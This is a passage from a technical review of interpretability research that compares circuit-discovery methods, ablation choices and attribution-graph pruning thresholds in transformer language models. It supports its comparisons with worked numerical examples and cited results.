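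2. Run the model on prompt pairs and adjust the mask values by gradient descent, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The training loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty for keeping too many edges.
3. Raise the target for the fraction of edges to remove as training goes on. For GPT-2 small, this takes 2,500 of the 3,000 training steps.
4. Round every mask value to 0 or 1, with a cutoff that leaves the desired number of edges.

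A second set of masks can switch off all the edges leaving a node at once. Without it, training had trouble removing enough edges.

The procedures return circuits of different sizes largely because edges depend on one another. If either of two edges into a node is enough for the task, activation patching gives both a score of zero, and a circuit of top-scoring edges leaves both out and fails. ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become essential. Edge Pruning can also keep only one of the two. But ACDC cannot restore an edge after removing it, so its result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment.

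Some edges in the indirect-object task score too low. Some heads in GPT-2 small stop later heads from copying the repeated name ("John" in the example). Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that EAP gives these heads low scores. A small circuit of top-scoring edges therefore leaves some of them out, although the task depends on them.

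Learning a mask by gradient descent may find a subgraph that produces the right output in a way the full model does not. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running circuit searches on networks whose trained weights they had reset. An older method that learns masks over nodes could still bring the output of these networks closer to its target, especially with zero ablation. They concluded that this method was somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

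Bhaskar and colleagues checked their circuits by removing each edge first from the full model and then from the circuit. Every edge that was important in the model was also important in the circuit. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, possibly because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks.

Twelve runs of Edge Pruning with different random starting masks produced circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but with only some of the same edges. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in at least one of the two. At 60%, two circuits of 812 edges (2.5% of the graph) would have about 609 in common. The number of edges can therefore be stable even when many individual edges are interchangeable.

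### Edge counts from 2023 to 2026

Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 edges, about 3.2% of the graph, in the circuit that earlier researchers had mapped by hand for the indirect-object task. For the year-span task, ACDC kept 68 edges (0.2%), all of which researchers had already found by hand.

The 68 edges are those that passed a threshold on KL divergence, so we can't tell from their number alone how well the circuit performs. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested circuits of similar and larger size in a copy of GPT-2 small that had received some further training. The top 64 edges by EAP-IG score reached 66% faithfulness and the top 128 reached 88%, measured on the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones.

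The table below compares methods at equal numbers of edges. The first three rows come from Bhaskar and colleagues and the next three from Gu and colleagues. Edge counts in these six rows are approximate. The last two rows show Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Method | Task | Edges kept | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Indirect object | 1,100 (3.4%) | KL divergence 3.47 | 21 seconds |
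| ACDC | Indirect object | 1,100 (3.4%) | KL divergence 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | Indirect object | 1,100 (3.4%) | KL divergence 0.25 | 46 minutes |
| EAP | Indirect object | 1,950 (6%) | Logit difference 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | Indirect object | 1,950 (6%) | Logit difference 3.48, KL divergence 0.190 | 49 minutes |
| Hybrid | Indirect object | 1,950 (6%) | Logit difference 3.42, KL divergence 0.188 | 26 minutes |
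| Edge Pruning | True-or-false logic, instructions only | 1,041 (0.027%) | 79.25% accuracy (full model: 82.00%) | about 35 hours on 32 GPUs |
| Edge Pruning | True-or-false logic, with worked examples | 1,464 (0.038%) | 87.25% accuracy (full model: 89.25%) | about 35 hours on 32 GPUs |

Guessing evenly between the two names gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. At 1,100 edges, the EAP and ACDC circuits were further than this from the model's predictions, while the Edge Pruning circuit was much closer. More data did not help EAP: when Bhaskar and colleagues increased the number of examples from 200 to 100,000, its divergence rose from 3.47 to 3.78, while Edge Pruning's fell to 0.20. They also found that Edge Pruning needed only about 390 edges (1.2%) to match an ACDC circuit with about 1,040 (3.2%).

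The hybrid method of Gu and colleagues uses EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges and Edge Pruning to choose among the rest. The EAP cut is deliberately loose so that low-scoring edges that matter in combination can survive. The surviving edges' scores set the starting mask values for Edge Pruning. The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone, with nearly the same faithfulness, and kept the heads that block the repeated name. Gu and colleagues tested it only on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and they have not tuned the EAP threshold.

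Gu and colleagues also judge from a plot that the EAP scores are generally normally distributed. In a normal distribution centred on zero, the top 6% of edges by absolute score would account for 17% of the total absolute score. Yet the top 6% by EAP produced a logit difference of 3.13. Hanna and colleagues measured 3.80 for the full model, though on different prompts. If the scores do follow that distribution, a circuit can reproduce most of a behaviour while accounting for a small share of the total score.

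On CodeLlama-13B, the task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The two circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's 3,872,820 edges. Their accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's, but this overstates their faithfulness. Each circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% to 91% of the prompts, so the disagreements must include some prompts that only the model got right and some that only the circuit got right.

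The circuits for the two kinds of prompt share 653 edges. Those edges alone reached 72.50% accuracy with instructions and 68.25% with examples. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt rely on much of the same mechanism, but that each needs something more.

### Ranking edges for every circuit size at once

Edge Pruning has to train a new mask for each circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one ranking that works for all sizes:

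1. Give every edge a score of zero.
2. At each training step, choose a pair of prompts and a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of edges.
3. Add the same constant c to every score and set each mask value to 1/(1 + e^(−(score + c))). Choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
4. Mix the clean and corrupted values according to the mask, run the model and adjust the scores to improve the chosen metric.

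With three edges scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with the budget, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. In comparisons on nodes, training separate masks for a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as this method.

Matryoshka attribution ranks first on the MIB benchmark for locating circuits, with an average CPR of 5.6 for edge circuits, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. At 5.6, the circuits' average effect on the logit difference was several times the full model's. Arora and colleagues trained the scores to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out edges that work against the right answer.

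Arora and colleagues also point out that small circuits have little effect on CPR. The benchmark measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of that range. They therefore introduced a second measure, compactness, which averages the fraction of prompts on which the circuit ranks the clean prompt's answer above the corrupted prompt's. The average is taken over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Their method also did well on this measure, but neither score gives the number of edges needed for a set faithfulness, so neither can be compared with the 390 edges that Edge Pruning kept.

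### Higher targets need many more edges

Elimadi's main experiment measured how circuit size depends on the faithfulness target. He trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training. The adversarial version also had to predict well after an attack shifted its token vectors in directions chosen to increase its error. Both models chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts in the indirect-object task.

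He then scored all 32,491 edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, using swapped names for the corrupted versions, and kept the top k. He tried 16 values of k: the powers of two from 1 to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and the full graph. The table gives the smallest value tested that reached each target, with faithfulness based on the logit difference.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust (adversarially trained) model |
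|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges (1.6%) | 1,000 edges (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

In the standard model, the first 1,000 edges gave 87% faithfulness and the next 7,000 added only four percentage points. The model therefore needs 3% of its edges to reach 85% and about half of them to reach 95%. The jump in edges needed was even larger on the year-span task, where the standard model reached 92% with 256 edges (0.8%) but did not reach 95% until 8,000 (25%).

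The exact counts are uncertain because the values of k are far apart. The standard model reaches the 95% target somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000 edges and the robust model somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000, so the ratio could be from 4 to 16.

Adding edges also does not always raise faithfulness. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges, fell to 92% with 4,000 and rose to 98% with 8,000. If faithfulness also had to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, only twice as many.

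The robust models' advantage held up in further tests. Four adversarially trained models passed Elimadi's checks that their robustness was genuine, and all four needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. He also trained a standard and a robust model on a different collection of text. For 95%, the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the robust model needed 2,000. Changing only the additional training text had halved the standard model's count.

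These counts are upper limits on the size of the smallest possible circuit, because Elimadi kept the top-scoring edges and did not search for better combinations. He ranked edges by absolute score, so his smallest circuits may include edges that push towards the wrong name. With 64 edges, the standard model's faithfulness was −46%, which is worse than corrupting every edge.

The same faithfulness percentage can also mean different things, depending on the corrupted prompt. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and swapping the names reverses it to −4. At 87% faithfulness, the circuit's logit difference is −4 + 0.87 × 8 = 2.96, or 74% of the full model's. At 50%, it is 0, so the circuit gives both names the same logit. If the corrupted prompt instead uses unrelated names and gives a logit difference of 0, 87% faithfulness means 87% of the full model's logit difference.

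### What the ablated edges still carry

Circuit size also depends on what replaces the edges outside the circuit. Suppose a head's output contains two numbers. The first is always 5 and indicates that a name comes next. The second indicates which name, and is 3 for "Mary" and −3 for "John".

| Replacement | First number | Second number | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Nothing, since the head works normally |
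| Zero | 0 | 0 | Both that a name comes next and which name |
| Mean over prompts with each answer equally often | 5 | 0 | Which name |
| Counterfactual value from a prompt with the names swapped | 5 | −3 | Which name, strongly enough to outweigh the wrong one |

Zero ablation requires the circuit to include the edges that make the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation and counterfactual ablation (also called resample ablation) do not, because they preserve this constant information in the edges outside the circuit. A circuit can therefore be smaller under either of them.

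*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that whether a circuit needs an edge can depend on the ablation method. The paper uses a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge gives the attention head information about each token's position, which is the same for every input of the same length. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which removes the information, but not under counterfactual ablation, which leaves it intact.

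Conmy and colleagues compared the results of three search methods with the circuit for zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated counterfactual ablation. The methods appeared to miss edges. Miller and colleagues used the circuit for counterfactual ablation as the correct answer instead, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

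Miller and colleagues also retested the hand-mapped circuit for the indirect-object task. The original study reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when the heads outside it were replaced with their mean values. That test ablated whole nodes, so it kept every edge between the circuit's heads, including edges outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

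Counterfactual ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, ignoring the circuit's distinction between positions, also lowered the scores. With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed, so they did not measure how many edges each ablation method would require. But a researcher who adds edges until the score reaches 87% would stop at a different number of edges with each method.

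The same researchers found a larger effect in a circuit that a 2.8-billion-parameter model uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit's accuracy fell to zero when they switched from mean to counterfactual ablation. Ablating the whole model with mean values gave chance accuracy of one third, while counterfactual values pushed its answers towards a particular wrong sport.

How researchers average over prompts can matter as much as the ablation. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. The circuit's average is 85% of the model's average, but the average of the two percentages (75% and 500%) is 288%. For the hand-mapped circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave much higher scores than the original method. Individual prompts varied widely, and a few had scores in the tens of thousands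 of per cent. The circuit's average of 87% was therefore partly the result of prompts where it overshot the model making up for prompts where it fell short.

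## Influence shares in pruned attribution graphs

The circuit searches described so far remove edges and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Ameisen and colleagues instead prune their attribution graphs by deciding in advance what share of the total influence to keep, normally 80%, and discarding the rest without running the model again. Their default settings leave about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. The 80% refers to something narrower than the share of the prediction that these edges account for.

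### The pruning algorithm

The algorithm first removes nodes and then removes edges between the nodes that remain:

1. Take absolute edge weights and normalise each node's inputs to add up to 1, as in the path-length calculation.
2. Add up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output, where a path's strength is again the product of its normalised weights. The total is the node's influence. With the same matrix A as before, A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I gives all of these sums at once. When the graph has several output nodes, one for each likely next token, weight each by its probability.
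3. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down while their running total stays within 80% of the sum of all influences.
4. Normalise the weights again in the smaller graph and recompute the influences. Score each edge by its normalised weight times the influence of the node it enters, counting an output node's influence as its probability.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together hold 98% of the total edge score.

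Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary. They chose the values by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read.

### A five-node example

Suppose a graph has one input token, one error node, two features and one output. The error node stands for the part of the model's computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce, and it has no inputs.

| Node | Inputs with raw weights | Normalised weights |
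|---|---|---|
| Output | Feature 2: +6, token: +3, feature 1: −1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | Feature 1: +2, error: +2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | Token: +4, error: +4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Feature 1 has two paths to the output, one direct and one through feature 2, so its influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. The same calculation for the other nodes gives a total of 2.0.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
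|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Token | 0.5 | 55% |
| Error | 0.5 | 80% |
| Feature 1 | 0.4 | 100% |

An 80% threshold removes feature 1 and, with it, four of the seven edges. The remaining edges run from feature 2 to the output, from the token to the output, and from the error node to feature 2. After renormalisation, their scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67. The lowest score is 20% of the total, so all three edges remain after the 98% cut.

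In real graphs, too, removing nodes accounts for most of the reduction in edges. An edge survives only if both of its nodes do, so keeping one node in ten would leave about one edge in a hundred if edges were spread evenly. Pruning the remaining edges would then reduce their number by another factor of five.

### What the 80% covers

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph passes through it. The walk starts at the output and at each step moves to one of the current node's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's normalised weight, until it reaches an input token or an error node. The sum of all influences is the average number of nodes the walk visits after leaving the output, which is 2 in the example.

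The threshold therefore covers 80% of visits, not 80% of paths. A path remains only if every node on it is kept. In the example, 40% of walks pass through feature 1, so pruning it leaves 60% of walks intact.

The longer the walks, the further the share left intact can fall below the share of node visits kept. Suppose each of 100 walks visits four nodes, and pruning removes 80 of the 400 visits. This could break as few as 20 walks, if all four visits are removed from each, or as many as 80, if each removed visit is in a different walk. Between 20% and 80% of the walks therefore stay intact. With five nodes per walk, a threshold that keeps 80% of visits could break every walk.

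The same reasoning gives a rough share for edges. Each lost visit removes the step into that node and, unless the walk ends there, the step out of it, so losing 20% of visits removes 20% to 40% of the steps. In a real graph, the surviving 0.2% of edges would carry 60% to 80% of the steps in the full graph, minus a little for the edge cut. That is still highly concentrated, but the 98% threshold is not a share of the original total. In the example, the three surviving edges hold all of the score in the pruned graph but only 60% of it in the full one.

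An influence share also differs from a share of the logit. If one feature adds 50 to the answer's logit and another subtracts 49, each receives about half of the influence, although together they add only 1. A path counts once for every node on it, so a path through six features and a token adds seven times as much to the total influence as an equally strong direct edge from the token.

### Completeness, replacement and error nodes

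Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of input weight that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the influence of the node receiving it. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that can be traced back to input tokens. In the random walk, completeness is the chance that a single step avoids an error node, and replacement is the chance that the whole walk does.

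In the full five-node graph, a walk takes two steps on average and ends at the error node half the time. Completeness is therefore 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, and replacement is 0.5. To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. Pruning feature 1 lowers completeness to 0.56 and replacement to 0.3.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain in a joint report by researchers at five organisations that when they remove a node from a graph, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token position. They take absolute values only after adding these contributions, so removed contributions with opposite signs can cancel, which would raise the pruned graph's replacement score.

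Replacement can be far lower than completeness because a walk has to avoid errors at every step. The pair of graphs mentioned earlier were for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The replacement score, which is the share of influence that reached back to the input tokens, was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, yet completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. In a rough model where every step has the same chance c of avoiding an error, a walk of n steps reaches a token with probability cⁿ. Taking completeness as c and replacement as cⁿ, the scores fit walks of about 2.2 and 4.0 steps, close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 on another prompt.

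The Dallas graph in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) fits the same model. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Google's Gemma 2 2B answers "Austin". Birardi and Paulo ran Gemma on several related prompts and grouped features that responded similarly. They placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups. The result had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for a public version of the graph in which a person picked 21 features. Both pairs of scores fit walks of about 3.4 steps.

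The 21 hand-picked features give 84% of the completeness score of the 458 features but only 57% of their replacement score. A small graph can explain most of the inputs to its important nodes while leaving most complete paths unexplained.

Neither score measures how well the transcoders reproduce the model's output. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further so that their next-token predictions came closer to the original model's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

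Error nodes sometimes make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

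### How size depends on the threshold

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt at four node thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first two columns give four points on a share curve for nodes. The top 27 nodes hold about 70% of the influence, or 2.6% each on average. The next 28 hold about 0.36% each, and the 99 nodes added between the two highest thresholds hold about 0.05% each. A few dozen nodes thus hold most of the influence, but the many weak ones add up. Raising completeness from 0.70 to 0.87 takes more than four times as many nodes.

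Pruned attribution graphs are still larger than the diagrams readers usually see. They often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To make a diagram, the researchers select the parts that seem most interesting and merge similar features into groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

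Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured how much the kept edges depend on the analyst's choice of thresholds. In one analysis, he pruned the same graphs with three settings: 60% of node influence and 95% of edge influence, the default 80% and 98%, and 90% and 99%. Each setting keeps every edge that the stricter ones keep. The strictest kept 625 edges, which he reports as 2.5% of the edges kept by at least one setting. His other counts imply about 6,800 edges at the default and 25,000 at the loosest. An analyst can therefore change the number of kept edges by a factor of 40 while using only plausible settings.

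Parekh then combined loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, and the reverse, so that no setting's graph simply contained another's. Across nine such settings, the edges shared by two pruned graphs made up on average about a third of the edges found in at least one of them. Two graphs of equal size with that much overlap share only about half of their edges. Parekh proposes reporting a consensus graph of the edges that survive every setting. Across 50 prompts on Gemma 2 2B and 20 on Llama 3.2 1B, this graph was about 40 times smaller than the union of the graphs from all the settings.

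According to Parekh, the 625 edges retain 78% of the full graph's influence. This figure is not comparable with the 80% threshold, because he adds up the raw absolute weights of the edges instead of the strengths of the paths they belong to. A strong edge therefore counts in full even if it leads into a feature that barely affects the output. He also credits about 6,200 other edges with 45% of total influence, but the two shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot belong to the same total. In the test with nine settings, the consensus graph retained more weight than random sets of the same number of edges from the union on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. If the consensus edges held most of the weight, random sets should almost never have matched them.

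### Diffusion and multilingual models

The reduction in size also depends on what researchers do before pruning. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the same 80% and 98% thresholds to FLUX.1 [schnell], a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Pruning reduced the number of nodes about 2.4-fold and edges 10-fold, compared with 10-fold and 500-fold for the language model.

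Much of the difference probably comes from the graphs they started with. A graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature appears at many positions in the image. Mazur and colleagues merge these copies first, which leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes. They also build the graph greedily, tracing the inputs of at most 1,000 of the most promising nodes and combining the edges from the rest into error nodes. As a result, many weak nodes are gone before pruning begins. They never prune error nodes, and they apply the 80% threshold separately to the text and image parts of the model, so each part keeps most of its own influence even if that part has little influence overall.

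Each of their graphs also explains the activation of only one feature at one denoising step, so a share of influence in it does not directly measure how concentrated the computation of the whole image is.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of 0.75 to 0.8 for small GPT-2-style models trained on mixtures of five languages. These are higher than the 0.61 that Ameisen and colleagues report for the "telephone" prompt. The paper lists its scores with its training results, so they probably describe graphs before pruning. The two studies used different models, transcoders and prompts, so the higher scores do not show that multilingual computation is easier to trace.

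Pruning thresholds also vary. Harrasse and colleagues keep 80% of node influence, but they give the edge threshold as 95% in the main text and 85% in the appendix. One of their published graphs uses a pruning level of 50%. Comparing the sizes of attribution graphs, even from the same paper, therefore requires checking these settings.

### Checking influence against ablation

To test whether influence predicts effects in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A feature's influence, which includes indirect paths, predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

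The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second feature's activation when the first was ablated. Few pairs had high influence and no ablation effect, or low influence and a large one.

This is good evidence that influence ranks features sensibly, but it does not validate the 80% figure, because calculating a share also requires accurate influence sizes. The test is also somewhat lenient because, with attention weights fixed as they were in these experiments, one feature's direct effect on another follows almost automatically from the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues note that such experiments mainly test the indirect effects.

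When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the original model and in the substitute, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its normal value. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism.

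A feature's influence is also a poor predictor of whether it controls a particular answer. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for the new one. When they tried to change the answer to Austin from each of the other 49 states' capitals, their labelled groups of features succeeded for 40 states and the hand-picked groups for 38. Features chosen by influence alone succeeded for at most 6, even when each attempt used about 100 features with more total influence than the labelled groups.

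Parekh found something similar when he copied node activations from one prompt into another with a different answer. Copying the consensus graph's nodes shifted the output towards the other answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for other nodes with matching influence. As with the two cabinet prompts, many influential features probably have similar values on both prompts, so copying them changes little.

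### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, pruning can remove a feature that determines where a head attends, even if the answer depends on it. A graph without that feature can still have high completeness and replacement scores, because error nodes account only for mistakes in reproducing the MLP blocks.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the token "B" and to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In further experiments, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option and play a crucial role in the answer. They think these features steer attention towards the right letter, though they describe much of this account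 as conjecture.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because those features are off. They have no nodes in the graph, so the total used to calculate the 80% excludes them.

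## Evidence that whole predictions need many edges

Kervadec and colleagues asked how many edges a model needs to reproduce its complete next-token distribution on ordinary text, without a special task or a corrupted prompt. They did not fix a share of influence to keep. *Sparse or Dense?*, the first of their two papers on this question, makes the strongest published case against concentration.

### How *Sparse or Dense?* measures density

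Kervadec and colleagues took 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words each, from a dataset called Wikitext. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Mistral families. For each fragment, they built subgraphs of different sizes:

1. Run the model once and record the vector that each edge carries. Edges are specific to token positions, so one attention edge is what one head copies from one position to another.
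2. Score each edge by its vector's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries.
3. Trace back from the last position's final state, as Ferrando and Voita do, keeping edges that score at least a threshold τ.
4. Run the model with all other edges set to zero and compare its next-token distribution with the original.
5. Repeat for 15 values of τ, from 10^−7, which keeps almost the whole graph, to 1, which keeps very few edges.

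Kervadec and colleagues dropped the proximity score because they found it to be a poor guide to how well a subgraph reproduces the distribution.

They measure the error as the total variation distance between the full model's probabilities P and the subgraph's probabilities Q:

ε = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the subgraph gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The error is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, although both favour the same token. Kervadec and colleagues chose this measure over KL divergence, which has no upper limit and can be dominated by errors on very unlikely tokens.

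Computation density is the area under the curve of error against the fraction s of edges kept:

ρ = ∫ ε(s) ds, with s running from 0 to 1.

The table compares two simple curves, each made of straight segments.

| Edges kept | Error if it falls steadily | Error if it drops early |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Density | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The steady curve encloses a triangle with an area of ½. For the other curve, the first 10% of edges contribute 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 and the remaining 90% contribute 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The first 1% of edges can add at most 0.01 to the density, so the density hardly depends on whether a model recovers its top token from 0.1% or 1% of its edges.

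### The error falls in a straight line

In OLMo2-7B, the error fell roughly linearly as the fraction of edges grew, with no sharp drop. The other 12 models showed the same pattern. Densities varied between inputs but centred on the middle of the range, as expected from the steady curve in the table.

With τ at 0.001, Kervadec and colleagues found subgraphs of OLMo2-7B that contained 30% of the edges on average. These subgraphs recovered at most the 20% nucleus, which is the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 20%. This set is often a single token, because a top token with a probability of 0.25 fills it alone. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, a 25-token input produces about 326,000 edges, so a subgraph with 30% of them has about 98,000 edges and still gets little more than the top token right.

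Kervadec and colleagues also ran two checks on OLMo2-7B with 1,000 fragments. Random connected subgraphs did worse than the chosen ones at every size, even though the random ones kept all the residual edges. Zeroing the chosen edges, except residual ones, did more damage than zeroing random edges. Choosing edges by vector size therefore works better than choosing them at random, but these checks don't show how close it comes to the best possible ranking.

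### Vector size is not causal effect

A large vector has no effect on the output if later components don't respond to its direction. Suppose five edges carry vectors of sizes 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1, and only the smallest affects the prediction. Adding edges to the subgraph from largest to smallest keeps the error at 1 until all five are included, which gives a density of 0.9. Adding the same edges in order of effect brings the error to 0 with the first edge, which gives a density of 0.1.

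The measured subgraphs give only an upper limit on how many edges a prediction needs. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better search could find sparser subgraphs, and that zero ablation may itself cause some of the error by producing abnormal activations.

In their later paper, Kervadec and colleagues tested one variation of the ablation. Suppose a head's attention weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the subgraph leaves out the third. Zeroing that edge after the softmax leaves weights of 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. Removing it before the softmax rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. The results were consistent with the main experiment. Both versions delete information outright, and the paper left replacing it with an average vector to future work. The choice of ablation can matter a great deal. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026)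 reports that zero ablation and resampling "disagree completely about the same neurons".

### A better search finds a small core

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues changed how the search chooses edges. They score each edge by dividing its norm by the total norm of all edges into the same node. They then repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that connects to the subgraph until they reach a fixed number of edges, instead of applying a threshold.

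Normalising the scores can help, as a small example shows. Suppose the output node receives vectors of sizes 10, 3, 3 and 3, and the largest comes from an earlier node that receives vectors of sizes 1 and 0.1. This is possible because an MLP block can turn a small vector into a large one. With a single threshold on raw size, the search has to keep five of the six edges to include the earlier node's main input. With normalised scores, it finds the strongest path in two steps, first adding the edge of size 10, which supplies 53% of the output node's total norm, and then the edge of size 1, which supplies 91% of the earlier node's.

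The new paper covers ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and inputs averaging 40 words. The error now fell steeply as subgraphs grew from 0.01% to 1% of the edges. About 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and 1% recovered the nucleus of top tokens that together hold 40% to 60% of the probability. Gains beyond 60% required roughly ten times as many edges. Both papers used the same error measure and main ablation method, so much of the density in the first paper probably came from how it searched for subgraphs.

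Longer inputs may explain part of the difference. Doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the number of attention edges, so if the number of useful edges stayed the same, their fraction would fall to about a quarter. With 32 layers and 32 heads, a 50-token input has about 1.27 million edges, and 0.1% of them is about 1,270, still far fewer than the 98,000 in the earlier example.

In Qwen3-14B, about half of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph were attention edges, 30% were residual edges and 20% were MLP edges. In the full graph, more than 99% of the edges are attention edges. In the 50-token example, the subgraph would therefore contain about 16% of all MLP edges but only 0.05% of all attention edges. Most of the core lies in the earlier layers, and the edges that refine the distribution come increasingly from attention in later layers.

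Beyond a 10% nucleus, the number of edges needed grew roughly exponentially with the size of the nucleus recovered. For example, if 0.1% of the edges recovered a 10% nucleus and 1% recovered a 50% nucleus, a 90% nucleus would take 10% of the edges. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that many fairly independent paths each add a little to the distribution. That is plausible, but a ranking of the edges that becomes less accurate further down could produce a similar curve.

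### What the metric demands

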